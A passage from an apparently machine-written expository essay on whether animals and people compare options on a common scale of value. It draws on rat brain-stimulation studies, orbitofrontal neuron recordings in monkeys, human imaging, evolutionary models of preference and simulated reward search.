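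The model also assumes that points for personality and work ethic can be added together, which Walasek and Brown deny. Their own account predicts the same result. Someone who judged by personality alone half the time, and by work ethic alone the other half, would also choose B half the time and A and S a quarter of the time each.

A candidate D who scored 7 on both attributes would help separate the two accounts. In a choice between A, B and D, a person who used one covering value at a time would never choose D, because D isn't the best on either attribute. A person who added up advantages would choose D whenever they had attended to both attributes in the three moments. Someone who insisted on at least 6 for each attribute would also choose D, without adding anything. The experimenter could then lower one of D's scores to 5 and raise the other to 10, in which case only a person who was making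 trade-offs would still choose D.

### Could evidence refute the common currency view?

Sripada says his view is empirical and could be false. He treats it as a set of separate claims about different areas of psychology. Strong evidence that people choose by fixed rules or ranks in one area would refute the view for that area, and the whole view would fail if most or all of the mechanisms he proposes were wrong.

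The separate claims can be tested. If time pressure alone predicted which heuristic people chose better than the heuristics' benefits and drawbacks did, that would be strong evidence against his account of how people select heuristics.

The general view is much harder to refute, because Sripada allows a common currency to operate in several places. It can apply to options or to strategies, and it can guide a choice directly or only shape earlier learning. If researchers find no overall values when people compare apartments, a defender can look for them in how people select a heuristic and, if they aren't there either, in how people learned it. Each of these explanations could be correct, but the view makes a risky prediction only if its defenders say in advance where the values will be found.

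Sripada claims only that people need a common currency, and he expects exceptions even among them. The egg-laying sea slug doesn't seem to weigh its eggs against a meal or to have learned to spare them, so it would be a counterexample to the broader claim that every agent needs one.

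## Does the brain represent options on one scale?

An animal that compares options on a common scale can make the same choices as one that follows separate rules, so neuroscientists have looked for the scale in the brain. They have found many areas whose activity rises with an option's value. But an area could respond to both food and money without putting them on one scale. Even if it did put them on one scale, its activity might not affect what the animal does, just as a speedometer measures a car's speed without controlling it.

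### Sugar against electrical stimulation

*On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) describes unusually direct evidence, because the experimenters put one of the two competing signals straight into the brain. Each rat had an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus. One tube delivered sugar solution into the rat's mouth and another drained it from the stomach, so the rat didn't fill up. The rat touched one of two empty spouts to choose between a fixed squirt of sugar and a burst of electrical pulses. The experimenters varied the number of pulses from trial to trial.

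The rat whose results they present nearly always took the sugar when the bursts of stimulation were weak, and the stimulation when they were strong. It also passed up bursts of 34 and 38 pulses that it would work for when there was no sugar. How strong the stimulation had to be therefore depended on the alternative, so the rat wasn't following a fixed rule such as "take the stimulation whenever it is strong enough".

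The researchers then combined the sugar with a burst that the rat liked equally well. A competing burst had needed about 48 pulses to draw the rat away from sugar alone, but needed 68 to draw it away from the combination. Shizgal (1998), in a longer work also called *On the neural computation of utility*, reports that five of six rats preferred the combination to the electrical stimulation alone.

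These results show that the two rewards add to each other, but not that the combination is worth exactly the sum of its parts, because pulses aren't units of value. Shizgal (1997) explains in *Neural basis of utility estimation* that the reward from stimulation climbs steeply as pulse frequency rises, then levels off. Twenty extra pulses could therefore add a lot of reward or only a little.

The same article describes a way to measure the gain. Animals often divide their time between two rewards in proportion to each one's strength multiplied by how often it comes. If a rat splits its time equally between a strong burst once a minute and a weak one twice a minute, the strong burst is worth twice as much. The values would add exactly if the burst that balanced the combination was worth twice the burst that balanced the sugar. This method works only for rats that divide their time in that proportion.

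The rats' bodily needs changed the value of tastes but mostly not the value of stimulation. A shortage of sodium made salty water more attractive, but the rats worked for stimulation as before. When the researchers closed the drain so that sugar built up in the stomach, one rat's preference for the combination of sugar and stimulation disappeared within half an hour. Two others came to prefer stimulation alone.

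Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain adjusts each taste for the body's needs before putting it on a single scale with brain stimulation. If the adjustment came after sugar and salt had each become a single number, a shortage of sodium would make sugar more attractive too. The finding that severe food restriction makes rats work for weaker stimulation fits this account badly, though Shizgal left open whether the restriction affects the value of the reward or makes the animals more eager in general.

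The single scale would also explain why rats value the stimulation. An electrode makes many neighbouring neurons fire together, which would scramble any code that depended on which neuron fired when. But rats value stimulation that makes a few neurons fire fast as much as stimulation that makes many fire slowly, so its value seems to depend only on the total number of impulses, which is a single quantity.

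This is good evidence that a rat's brain combines signals from sugar and stimulation, and that the rat's choices depend on the result. It doesn't show which neurons combine them. The stimulated neurons might normally carry the value of sugar, or their signal might combine with the value of sugar at a later stage.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

Recordings from single neurons can show more precisely what a signal represents. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area of the brain just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred the relative value of the juices from these choices. For example, if a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape juice is worth three drops of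 apple juice to that monkey.

Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis distinguishes three groups of neurons in this area:

- Offer value neurons track the value of one of the juices on offer.
- Chosen value neurons track the value of whichever offer the monkey takes.
- Chosen juice neurons signal which juice it takes.

In the example, a chosen value neuron would respond about equally when the monkey took one drop of grape juice and when it took three drops of apple juice. The number of drops and the kind of juice differ, but the value is the same. The offer value neurons are the kind of input a comparison would need, and the other two groups represent its outcome.

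### Food and money in the human brain

Human imaging covers a wider range of goods but in much less detail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 206 such studies, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable found that activity mostly rose with the value of an option in two areas, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes) and the ventral striatum (deeper in the brain). It rose both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as for rewards such as food.

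Other areas, including part of the insula, responded positively to value in some studies and negatively in others. Bartra and colleagues suggested that these areas respond most to very good and very bad things, as they would if they tracked arousal or how strongly something grabs attention. This makes it less likely that the responses in the first two areas reflect attention to anything striking, good or bad.

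Even if food and money activate the same brain area, the brain may not value them on the same scale. The smallest block of brain that a scanner can usually distinguish contains a huge number of neurons, so separate groups for food and money could lie side by side within it. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes the same uncertainty about social rewards. The neurons that assign value to fairness or friendship may be the ones that assign value to goods, or they may be a separate population, possibly in the same area.

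Exchange rates provide a better test. Suppose one person would give up $4 for a snack and another only $1. If a brain area puts food and money on one scale, it should respond to the snack about as strongly as to $4 in the first person and $1 in the second. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher scanned hungry people choosing between options that offered food or money, and reported in 2011 that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of both. Sripada points out that activity in this area and the ventral striatum also predicts people's exchange rates or choices between goods. If these areas just happened to contain two unrelated scales, we wouldn't expect their activity to match people's exchange rates.

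### Could the signals reflect something other than value?

A neuron's firing can correlate with an option's value even if the neuron doesn't represent value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that a valuable option also attracts attention, raises arousal and prompts more vigorous action. A neuron that responds to any of these will tend to fire more for better options. Hayden and Niv doubt that anyone has found neurons that represent an option's value on a cardinal scale, independent of the alternatives.

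The juice experiments rule out planned movement fairly well as an explanation. In a later version, reported in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022), both offers appeared in the centre of the screen, and the position of the target for each juice varied from trial to trial. A preference for grape juice therefore didn't correspond to any particular eye movement. Attention is harder to rule out, since an animal can shift it without moving its eyes.

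A neuron may also identify an outcome without representing its value. Most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and some fire less for better options. Hayden and Niv suggest that this would be expected if the neurons identified outcomes and there were only a few of them. If each neuron responded to three options with random strengths, its responses could rank the options in six orders. One of these runs from worst to best and another from best to worst, so a third of the neurons would seem to track value in one direction or the other.

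This objection is weaker when the amounts vary. A neuron that only identified grape juice would respond the same way to one drop as to three, and one that identified each offer separately would not be expected to respond alike to one drop of grape juice and three of apple. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) also describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to a smell associated with a certain juice. They respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, when the smell still identifies the same juice but the juice is worth less to the animal.

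Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis had shown that a computer program could identify from orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice, between 0.05 and 0.30 ml, a monkey was being offered. Since the monkeys had learned pictures for each amount, the program might have been distinguishing the four options by their identity rather than their value. If the neurons represent value, two offers of 0.05 ml that the monkey has never seen together should produce activity similar to that for a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

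Passing that test would show that the neurons can add amounts of one juice, but a common currency also requires combining different goods. In a 2019 study that addressed this more directly, Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Arkadiusz Stasiak and Wolfram Schultz offered monkeys bundles of two juices. They found orbitofrontal neurons that responded similarly to bundles the monkeys liked equally, even when the bundles contained different amounts of each juice.

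### Values that depend on the alternatives

In recordings that Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz published in 1999, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal represents a preference, the result of a comparison, and so can't be the value that went into it. They also cite experiments that presented options one at a time, in which responses to the second option reflected the difference between the two values.

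Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found the opposite in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some signals are stable but say that most findings show dependence on the alternatives. One possible explanation for both results is that neurons adjust their scale to the range of offers, because they can fire only so fast. The scale would then change only when the range did. According to WashU Medicine, researchers there have also found that orbitofrontal neurons switch to representing new juices when the juices on offer change. An animal could still compare the current options on one scale, but an observer could not tell what an option was worth from a neuron's firing rate without knowing what else had been on offer.

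Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that it is unclear how anyone could recognise a neuron that represents value. Researchers infer values from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with their measure of value. For example, directing people's attention to an item can make them prefer it, presumably without changing what it is worth, and orbitofrontal activity changes along with the preference. To show that a neuron represents value, a researcher would have to find cases where value and preference differ, but choices provide no independent measure of value.

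Some neurons may sometimes represent options on one scale. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) compares monkeys' choices when two juices were offered together with their choices when the juices were offered one after the other. The monkeys leaned further towards the juice they generally preferred when the offers came one after the other. The relative values that the researchers estimated from offer value neurons did not shift to match this bias, which seemed to arise late, after the monkeys had compared the juices. The neurons therefore weren't simply following the monkeys' choices. A critic could reply that the researchers identified these neurons by comparing their activity with choices in the first place. But the signal still behaves more like a value than a preference, because the relative values estimated from it stayed the same when the choices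 changed.

### What happens when researchers change the activity?

Recordings of neurons can't show that an animal uses a signal to choose, so researchers have stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex to see whether choices change as expected from the values encoded there.

*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that stimulating this area at 25 microamps or more biased monkeys' choices between juices, and that one bias depended on the range of values on offer. Ballesta and colleagues attribute this bias to extra activity in offer value neurons. Suppose grape offers range in value from 0 to 10 and apple offers from 0 to 5, and the neurons for each juice use 20 impulses a second to cover their range. Two extra impulses a second then represent 1 unit of value for grape but only 0.5 for apple, so stimulating both groups equally should favour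 grape. If the rest of the brain only compared firing rates, the extra impulses would cancel out. The bias therefore suggests that the monkey's choice depends on values, and that its brain corrects for the different ranges.

The 2022 experiment used much weaker currents of 5 to 15 microamps to study the comparison itself. Two monkeys saw one offer and then the other, usually about 400 times a session. The researchers stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42, on half of the trials in which the monkey had a real choice. Leaving aside the order of the offers, they modelled the choices like this:

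P(choose B) = Φ(steepness × ln(drops of B per drop of A / relative value))

Here the relative value is the number of drops of B that the monkey treats as equal to one drop of A, and Φ again converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. The steepness measures how consistently the monkey takes the better offer. Suppose the relative value is 2 and the monkey can have three drops of B or one of A. It takes B about 95% of the time if the steepness is 4, but about 79% of the time if the steepness is 2, even though the relative value is the same.

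Stimulation during the second offer reduced the steepness without changing the relative value. Stimulation during the first offer did not reduce the steepness. The monkeys can't compare two offers until they have seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the stimulation disrupted the comparison. The monkeys' error rates and response times hardly changed, which makes a general loss of interest unlikely. But the stimulation might instead have disturbed the monkeys' memory of the first offer, which they also need during the second.

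Shutting down the orbitofrontal cortex has less consistent effects. Ballesta and colleagues report that mice tended to repeat their last choice or lick on the same side when researchers switched the area off with light. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), rats chose as before when researchers inactivated the medial part of the area. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum note in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* (2021) that animals can make simple choices without the orbitofrontal cortex if they have experienced the values directly.

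### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which partly overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, can have great trouble with everyday decisions. One patient, known as EVR, could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide.

Group studies show smaller and less consistent effects. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed studies of such patients from 1990 to 2023. Some found that patients contradicted their earlier choices more often or had cyclical preferences, but the effects were small, and others found no cycles. When patients made the same choices repeatedly, their preferences varied more than usual but were still basically transitive. Results on risk and on waiting for larger rewards conflicted.

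The patients had more consistent trouble when values changed. They were slow to adjust when a previously good option became bad, and kept choosing pictures associated with a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Some recent work suggests they may also struggle when an option's value depends on how its features interact, not just on each feature separately.

This pattern fits Zhou and colleagues' point about familiar choices. The area may help people work out or update values without being necessary for every choice. Other areas may also compensate for the damage. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and reports that interfering with each affects decisions. If several areas can support the same comparison, evidence from damage to one of them can't rule out a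 common scale.

### Competition between actions

With so many areas involved, the brain may not compare options in one place. Christopoulos and Schrater distinguish goods-based theories, in which the brain chooses an option and then plans how to get it, from action-based theories, in which it prepares several movements at once and these compete until one wins. People who have to reach quickly when there are several possible targets often start by moving toward a point between them, which is hard to explain if they choose a target before planning the movement.

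Christopoulos and Schrater (2015), in *Dynamic Integration of Value Information into a Common Probability Currency*, propose a way to combine the value of a goal with the effort of reaching it. They score each option by its relative desirability:

relative desirability = P(reaching it costs least) × P(it pays most)

Suppose an animal can drink from a nearby puddle or a distant pool. The puddle has a 0.8 chance of being easier to reach and a 0.3 chance of offering more water, while the pool has chances of 0.2 and 0.7. Multiplying each option's two chances gives the puddle a score of 0.24 and the pool 0.14, so the animal sets off mostly towards the puddle, with some pull towards the pool. If a detour then makes the two equally easy to reach, the scores become 0.15 and 0.35, and the animal turns towards the pool. The model updates the scores throughout the movement, so the animal can start moving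 before it has finished deciding.

The model still puts options on a common scale, but the scale measures probability instead of value. Once the pool is almost certain to offer more water, making it ten times larger barely changes its score, even though the extra water might make a long walk worthwhile. The scale also works only if the payoffs are already comparable. The model can explain how the brain weighs effort against reward, but not how it weighs hunger against thirst, because the chance that water "pays most" has no meaning until food and water have a common measure.

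Hayden and Niv's more radical example of a distributed decision is how honeybees choose a new home. Sites differ in about 20 important features, but each scout typically checks only three or four features, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good site advertise it to other bees, and the sites compete for supporters. A site's number of supporters would correlate with its value, although no bee has calculated that value. Neurons could similarly gather support for an action without representing its overall value. But support is a common scale, like salience in Prescott and colleagues' robot, so the example is stronger evidence against a stored value for each option than against a shared scale.

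*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) argues that rules without a value stage can often reproduce the choices that value-based models predict. In a commentary on the paper, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) pointed to evidence beyond behaviour: neurons in these areas encode value, and damage to the same areas disrupts economic choices. The damage studies have turned out to be too inconsistent to support his argument fully, but later stimulation experiments support it.

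The two sides may also disagree less than it seems about what counts as an action. *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (Fine and Hayden, 2021) treats the entire prefrontal cortex as a hierarchy that strengthens or weakens possible plans, with goal selection at the top. If "get the grape juice" counts as a plan, neurons that represent the value of grape juice could be part of a competition between actions.

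### From shared activity to choice

Brain imaging provides the broadest evidence of shared activity, since the same areas respond to food, money and many other rewards. The evidence for a shared scale comes from exchange rates between rewards in people, equal responses to equally valued juices in monkeys, and the way the rewarding effect of sugar adds to that of brain stimulation in rats. Only experiments that change brain activity show that choices depend on such a signal, and stimulation supports this more clearly than damage does.

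These findings come from different species, brain areas and goods. The monkey studies provide the most detailed evidence that choices depend on values in particular neurons, but the monkeys were choosing between juices, which all relieve thirst. Grape and apple juice are much easier to put on one scale than water and safety. The human studies cover goods as different as food and money, but most only show correlations.

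An experimenter could combine the two kinds of evidence by letting monkeys choose between juice and solid food while varying their hunger and thirst. If offer value neurons used one scale, their firing should reveal an exchange rate between juice and food that changes with the monkeys' needs. Weak stimulation should then shift the monkeys' choices by the amount this rate predicts.

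## Why would evolution produce preferences?

An internal scale of value requires brain tissue, which uses energy, and comparing options takes time that an animal may not have. Natural selection should favour such a scale only if it improves the animal's choices enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Spurrett (2018) argues in *The Descent of Preferences* that it often does, because preferences help an animal use its body efficiently.

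### Spurrett's efficiency argument

Most acts have several drawbacks and several benefits. A trip to a waterhole uses energy and salt, exposes the animal to predators, and takes time it could use for something else. It also provides water and perhaps a chance to mate. How much each of these matters depends on how hungry, thirsty or tired the animal is. Spurrett argues that an animal can handle this complexity if it has internal states that attach an expected value to each available act, and those values change with its needs and surroundings.

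Ten goods form 45 pairs, so an animal would need 45 separate exchange rates but only ten values on one scale. If the animal becomes thirsty, it has to revise the nine rates that involve water but only one of the values. Separate rates can also contradict each other. If a berry is worth two sips of water and a nut is worth two berries, a nut should be worth four sips, but the animal's separate rate for nuts and water might put it at three sips.

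An animal could get by with nine exchange rates if it valued everything else in water and worked out the other rates from those. But water would then be its currency, and all nine rates would rise sharply whenever the animal had drunk its fill. Spurrett makes a similar point about calories. No concrete quantity is always scarce for an animal, so he thinks the scale has to measure something more abstract, namely utility.

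This efficiency matters most for an animal whose body parts have several uses. Spurrett imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with one appendage for drinking, another for eating and a third for scratching. Its activities would rarely get in each other's way, but it would be enormous and would carry many parts it hardly ever used. Real animals use the same legs to walk, scratch and fight, so they have to choose between those uses. A car's airbag has only one use, so its sensor can trigger it without comparing options.

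The animal's situation also has to be complex in ways that matter to it. If one simple cue always called for the same response, a reflex would be enough. Even in a complex situation, selection can produce preferences only if their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and the existing nervous system can evolve to produce them. Spurrett therefore claims only that preferences can make an animal more efficient. Shizgal and Conover made the stronger claim that orderly choice requires a single scale.

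Representing values may take fewer extra resources than it seems, because an animal can use circuits it already needs for movement. In 1999, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher reported that the activity of neurons that help direct monkeys' eye movements also varied with the reward the monkeys could expect from each movement. The monkeys didn't need a separate stage between seeing and moving to carry that information.

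The brain's limited resources could also explain why real preferences are incomplete and inconsistent. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so they signal how an option compares with a changing baseline instead of its absolute worth. An animal can save effort by first choosing between foraging and resting, and only then between foods, so it may never compare a specific food with rest. Different parts of the brain may also have their own simplified versions of a preference. Spurrett suggests this could be why a recovering addict's attention still turns to signs of the drug.

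These qualifications make the argument harder to test. The argument is compatible with an animal that has a full set of preferences, one that ranks only foods, and, if the disadvantages of having preferences are large enough, one that has none. Comparing related species would be more informative. If Spurrett is right, those with more varied behaviour and surroundings should trade off more kinds of goods.

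### Could animals manage with drives?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks most animals don't need preferences. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out his argument from the 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. The argument starts with the simplest kind of control, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air, which often comes from an attacking predator.

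Such simple systems fail when cues are ambiguous or other organisms send false ones. Cuckoos lay eggs that look like a reed warbler's, so the warbler has to combine several clues, such as the egg's size and colour, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Sterelny argues that problems like this can lead organisms to evolve belief-like states.

Sterelny thinks an animal's needs are easier to track than cuckoos, which gain by deceiving other birds. The parts of an organism share an interest in its success, so none gains by misleading the others, and selection should make internal signals clear and reliable. Thirst can then make an animal drink without any preference about drinks, and a built-in ranking of drives can settle conflicts between them. He allows that humans, and perhaps a few other species, also have preferences, which help them plan and cope with needs their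 ancestors never had.

Spurrett replies that internal signals can be honest and still be hard to use. Salt receptors respond differently depending on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things. A person's sense of temperature combines signals from receptors spread unevenly over the skin. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on the nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. He also doubts that the body is free of conflict, since other organisms live inside it and an individual's genes don't all benefit from the same things.

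This shows that a need can be hard to measure, but not that an animal must put different needs on one scale. An animal could combine all its temperature signals into an accurate drive to seek warmth and still rank that drive strictly below hunger. Spurrett's better objection is that a strict ranking wastes opportunities. If hunger always comes first, an animal will stay in the cold for one more seed. An animal that switches between modes, such as foraging and fleeing, must also decide when to switch, which again means weighing gains against losses.

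Sterelny and Spurrett disagree partly over what "preference" means. Sterelny uses the word for a representation of a goal that an animal can use in planning, while Spurrett uses it for any state that ranks acts by value. If drives vary in strength and the stronger one determines what the animal does, then drives do much of what Spurrett thinks preferences do. The two views differ most clearly over animals whose drives have a fixed order.

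### Why wouldn't selection make animals want only offspring?

Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an animal that fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants. It would eat because it knew that eating helps it survive and reproduce, whether or not it enjoyed food.

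No animal knows enough to choose foods by their effect on its descendants. People would have to know how nutrients such as vitamin A affect their health and their chances of having healthy children, and they couldn't learn this quickly enough by trial and error. Natural selection can much more easily adjust how much people like carrots. The liking for sweetness is a similar shortcut, since it requires no knowledge of nutrition.

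Samuelson and Swinkels use a simple model to work out how strong such a liking should be. An animal can eat or refuse, and each choice gives it some chance of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has an additional utility of y for its own sake. The animal eats if:

y + estimated chance of success if it eats > estimated chance of success if it refuses

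In one example, an animal's chance of success after eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it correctly. The chance after refusing is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1.

If y is 0, the animal is undecided whenever its two estimates are equal. In those cases eating succeeds 1/2 of the time on average and refusing succeeds 1/3 of the time, so selection favours some liking for eating. The best value of y is 1/3. At that value, when the animal is undecided, eating succeeds 1/3 of the time on average, the same as refusing. This liking raises the animal's overall chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An animal that knew the true odds would succeed 55.6% of the time.

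The liking for an act that best serves an animal's fitness is the one that corrects its mistakes in close choices, and this liking doesn't measure how much the act contributes to fitness. People needn't enjoy courtship for its own sake, for example, if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. So even if pleasure evolved to guide choices towards fitness, two equally pleasant acts could contribute very different amounts to fitness.

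Selection may also favour tastes that depend on which options are in view. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt better than the risk of a future famine, so their judgement deserved more weight when they were deciding whether to hunt than when they had food in front of them. A fixed utility for steak can't lead to good decisions in both cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eating a steak adds 2 to utility and leaving a visible steak uneaten subtracts 3. Eating a steak on the table is then 5 better than refusing it, so refusing takes a very strong reason. The steak from a hunt adds only 2, which a moderate danger can outweigh.

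This could explain why cashews are hard to resist on the table but easy to leave in the cupboard. It also means that people whose choices don't fit one fixed utility per food aren't necessarily badly designed. The argument depends on people using the same rule to process all their information. If selection could give them the right rule for every situation, it would again be best for them to want only descendants.

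### Happiness relative to expectations

The value people feel may also depend on what they expected. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions and argue that evolution favours a tool that measures success against a changing benchmark. A 2005 draft of their paper derives this from two limits: the brain can produce only a certain range of happiness, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

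Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a gatherer can't detect differences smaller than 0.05 (the numbers are invented, and the example ignores luck). If her happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 pieces, plans that yield 90 and 100 pieces differ by only 0.01, so she can't tell which is better. If it rises evenly from 0 at 80 pieces to 1 at 120, the plans differ by 0.25 and she picks the better one. Both scales rank the plans in the same order, but only the second makes the difference large enough to notice. In Rayo and Becker's basic model, the best scale jumps from 0 to 1 at the amount she can expect from her best plan.

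Her benchmark has to move as her prospects change. If yesterday's harvest is the best guide to today's, it becomes her benchmark, so she gets used to plenty. If the weather affects everyone, her neighbours' harvests help show whether a bad day was her own fault, so she compares herself with them. In one version of the model, her benchmark is her last harvest plus the latest change in the neighbours' average. If that average rises permanently from 100 to 150 while her own harvest stays at 100, her benchmark jumps to 150 and then returns to 100, so she is likely to be unhappy at first but then gets used to their success.

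People do get used to higher incomes and compare themselves with others, but Rayo and Becker designed the model to explain those facts, so this is weak evidence for it.

A moving benchmark can also create bad incentives. A gatherer who knows that a large harvest will raise her benchmark might gather less today so that she enjoys tomorrow's harvest more. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience reduces this problem. This separation could explain why people often overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. It might also partly explain why people don't always want things in proportion to how much they like them.

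### Searching for the best inborn reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to find which inborn rewards lead to the highest fitness. They gave each agent a fixed rule that converted its condition into a reward, let it learn from that reward during its lifetime, and measured the average fitness each rule produced.

In the first experiment, agents lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares. One corner had food and another had water, and the locations varied between agents. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step it wasn't hungry, but a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking didn't add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step.

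Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward rules. The best one differed from the fitness measure:

| Condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The effect of thirst on an agent's reward mattered more when the agent was hungry, because agents were so rarely free of hunger. A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. The best fitness-based rule could distinguish only between being hungry and not hungry, and every rule that beat it included an extra penalty for being thirsty while hungry. If a rule made relief from thirst too rewarding, agents drank too much and didn't eat often enough.

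An agent rewarded only for eating should eventually learn to drink as well, since drinking makes later meals possible. With the inborn penalty, agents didn't have to discover this. They still had to learn where the water was, because its location differed between environments.

In the second experiment, agents could get food only by opening a box and eating immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps and contained food for the next 10,000. Singh and colleagues searched over 54,000 rules, and the best one made it less unpleasant for a hungry agent to have a box half open. Agents with this rule learned to open boxes while they were still empty, whereas agents with the best fitness-based rule had to learn after the food arrived. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to play and curiosity.

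The best rules came from an exhaustive search, so the experiments don't show that evolution would find them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) describes a design closer to natural selection. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and uses it to learn, and its chances of reproducing and dying depend on its age and energy.

As in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward was a single number, so the agents had a common currency before the search began. The search then found a good exchange rate between food and water. Agents whose penalty for thirst was too small or too large ate less over their lives.

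## How does experience form and change preferences?

The simulated agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments inherited a fixed penalty for thirst, so they only had to learn where the water was. Rats seem to inherit less. In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) describe young rats that ate much less than they needed the first time they went hungry, but quickly learned to eat more. Rat pups didn't look for food when hungry, or water when thirsty, unless they had already eaten or drunk in that state. Even a thirsty animal's preference for water may therefore depend partly on experience.

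### Learning what a drink is worth

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argue that an animal has to learn what food or drink is worth in each bodily state by consuming it in that state. They call this incentive learning.

In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) let 32 rats taste a flavoured drink, half while thirsty and half while they had plenty of water. They then made all the rats thirsty and trained them to press a lever for the drink. Before the test, half of each group got unlimited water. During the test, pressing the lever no longer produced anything, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned about the drink.

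If thirst controlled the pressing directly, every rat that was no longer thirsty should have pressed less. Only those that had tasted the drink while not thirsty did so:

| State at first tasting | State at test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

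Each group had only eight rats, and only the difference between the bottom row and the other three was statistically reliable. When the lever started to deliver the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their earlier rates. The drink had become less rewarding to the rats that weren't thirsty, but half of them could not have known this until they drank it.

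A second experiment ruled out a general loss of energy as the explanation. Twenty-four rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tasted one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. Once the rats were no longer thirsty, they worked less for the drink they had tasted when not thirsty than for the other.

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a fall in thirst immediately reduces the reward from a drink. Experiments suggest that an animal can keep expecting the old value until it experiences the new reward.

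Burton and Balleine list similar results for hunger, heat, drugs and sex. Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, found the effect in mice, using groups of 5 to 11. Mice that had learned to work for sugar water after two hours without food worked harder after 16 hours without food, but only if they had tasted the sugar water while that hungry. Some of the comparisons were borderline, but the results were clearer for the opposite change, from 16 hours to two. When the researchers weakened activity in the orbitofrontal cortex during the tasting, the mice's licking still reflected the change in the sugar water's appeal, but the mice didn't adjust how hard they worked for it the next day. Reacting to a changed reward and learning from it therefore seem to be separate processes.

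Some preferences change without such learning. When researchers made rats short of salt, for example, the rats approached a cue for salt that they had always found unpleasant. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* points out the apparent contradiction, and *Motivational control of goal-directed action* resolves it by distinguishing two processes. Bodily states directly change how animals respond to cues that predict food or drink, but affect actions such as lever pressing only through what the animal has learned the outcome is worth. But when researchers trained thirsty rats with sugar water and salt water and then made them hungry, the hunger directly increased the rats' work for sugar. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of tasting the food again also depended on how long the rats had trained, and Burton and Balleine say that changes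 in drive affect habits directly.

### Why starlings prefer food they met when hungry

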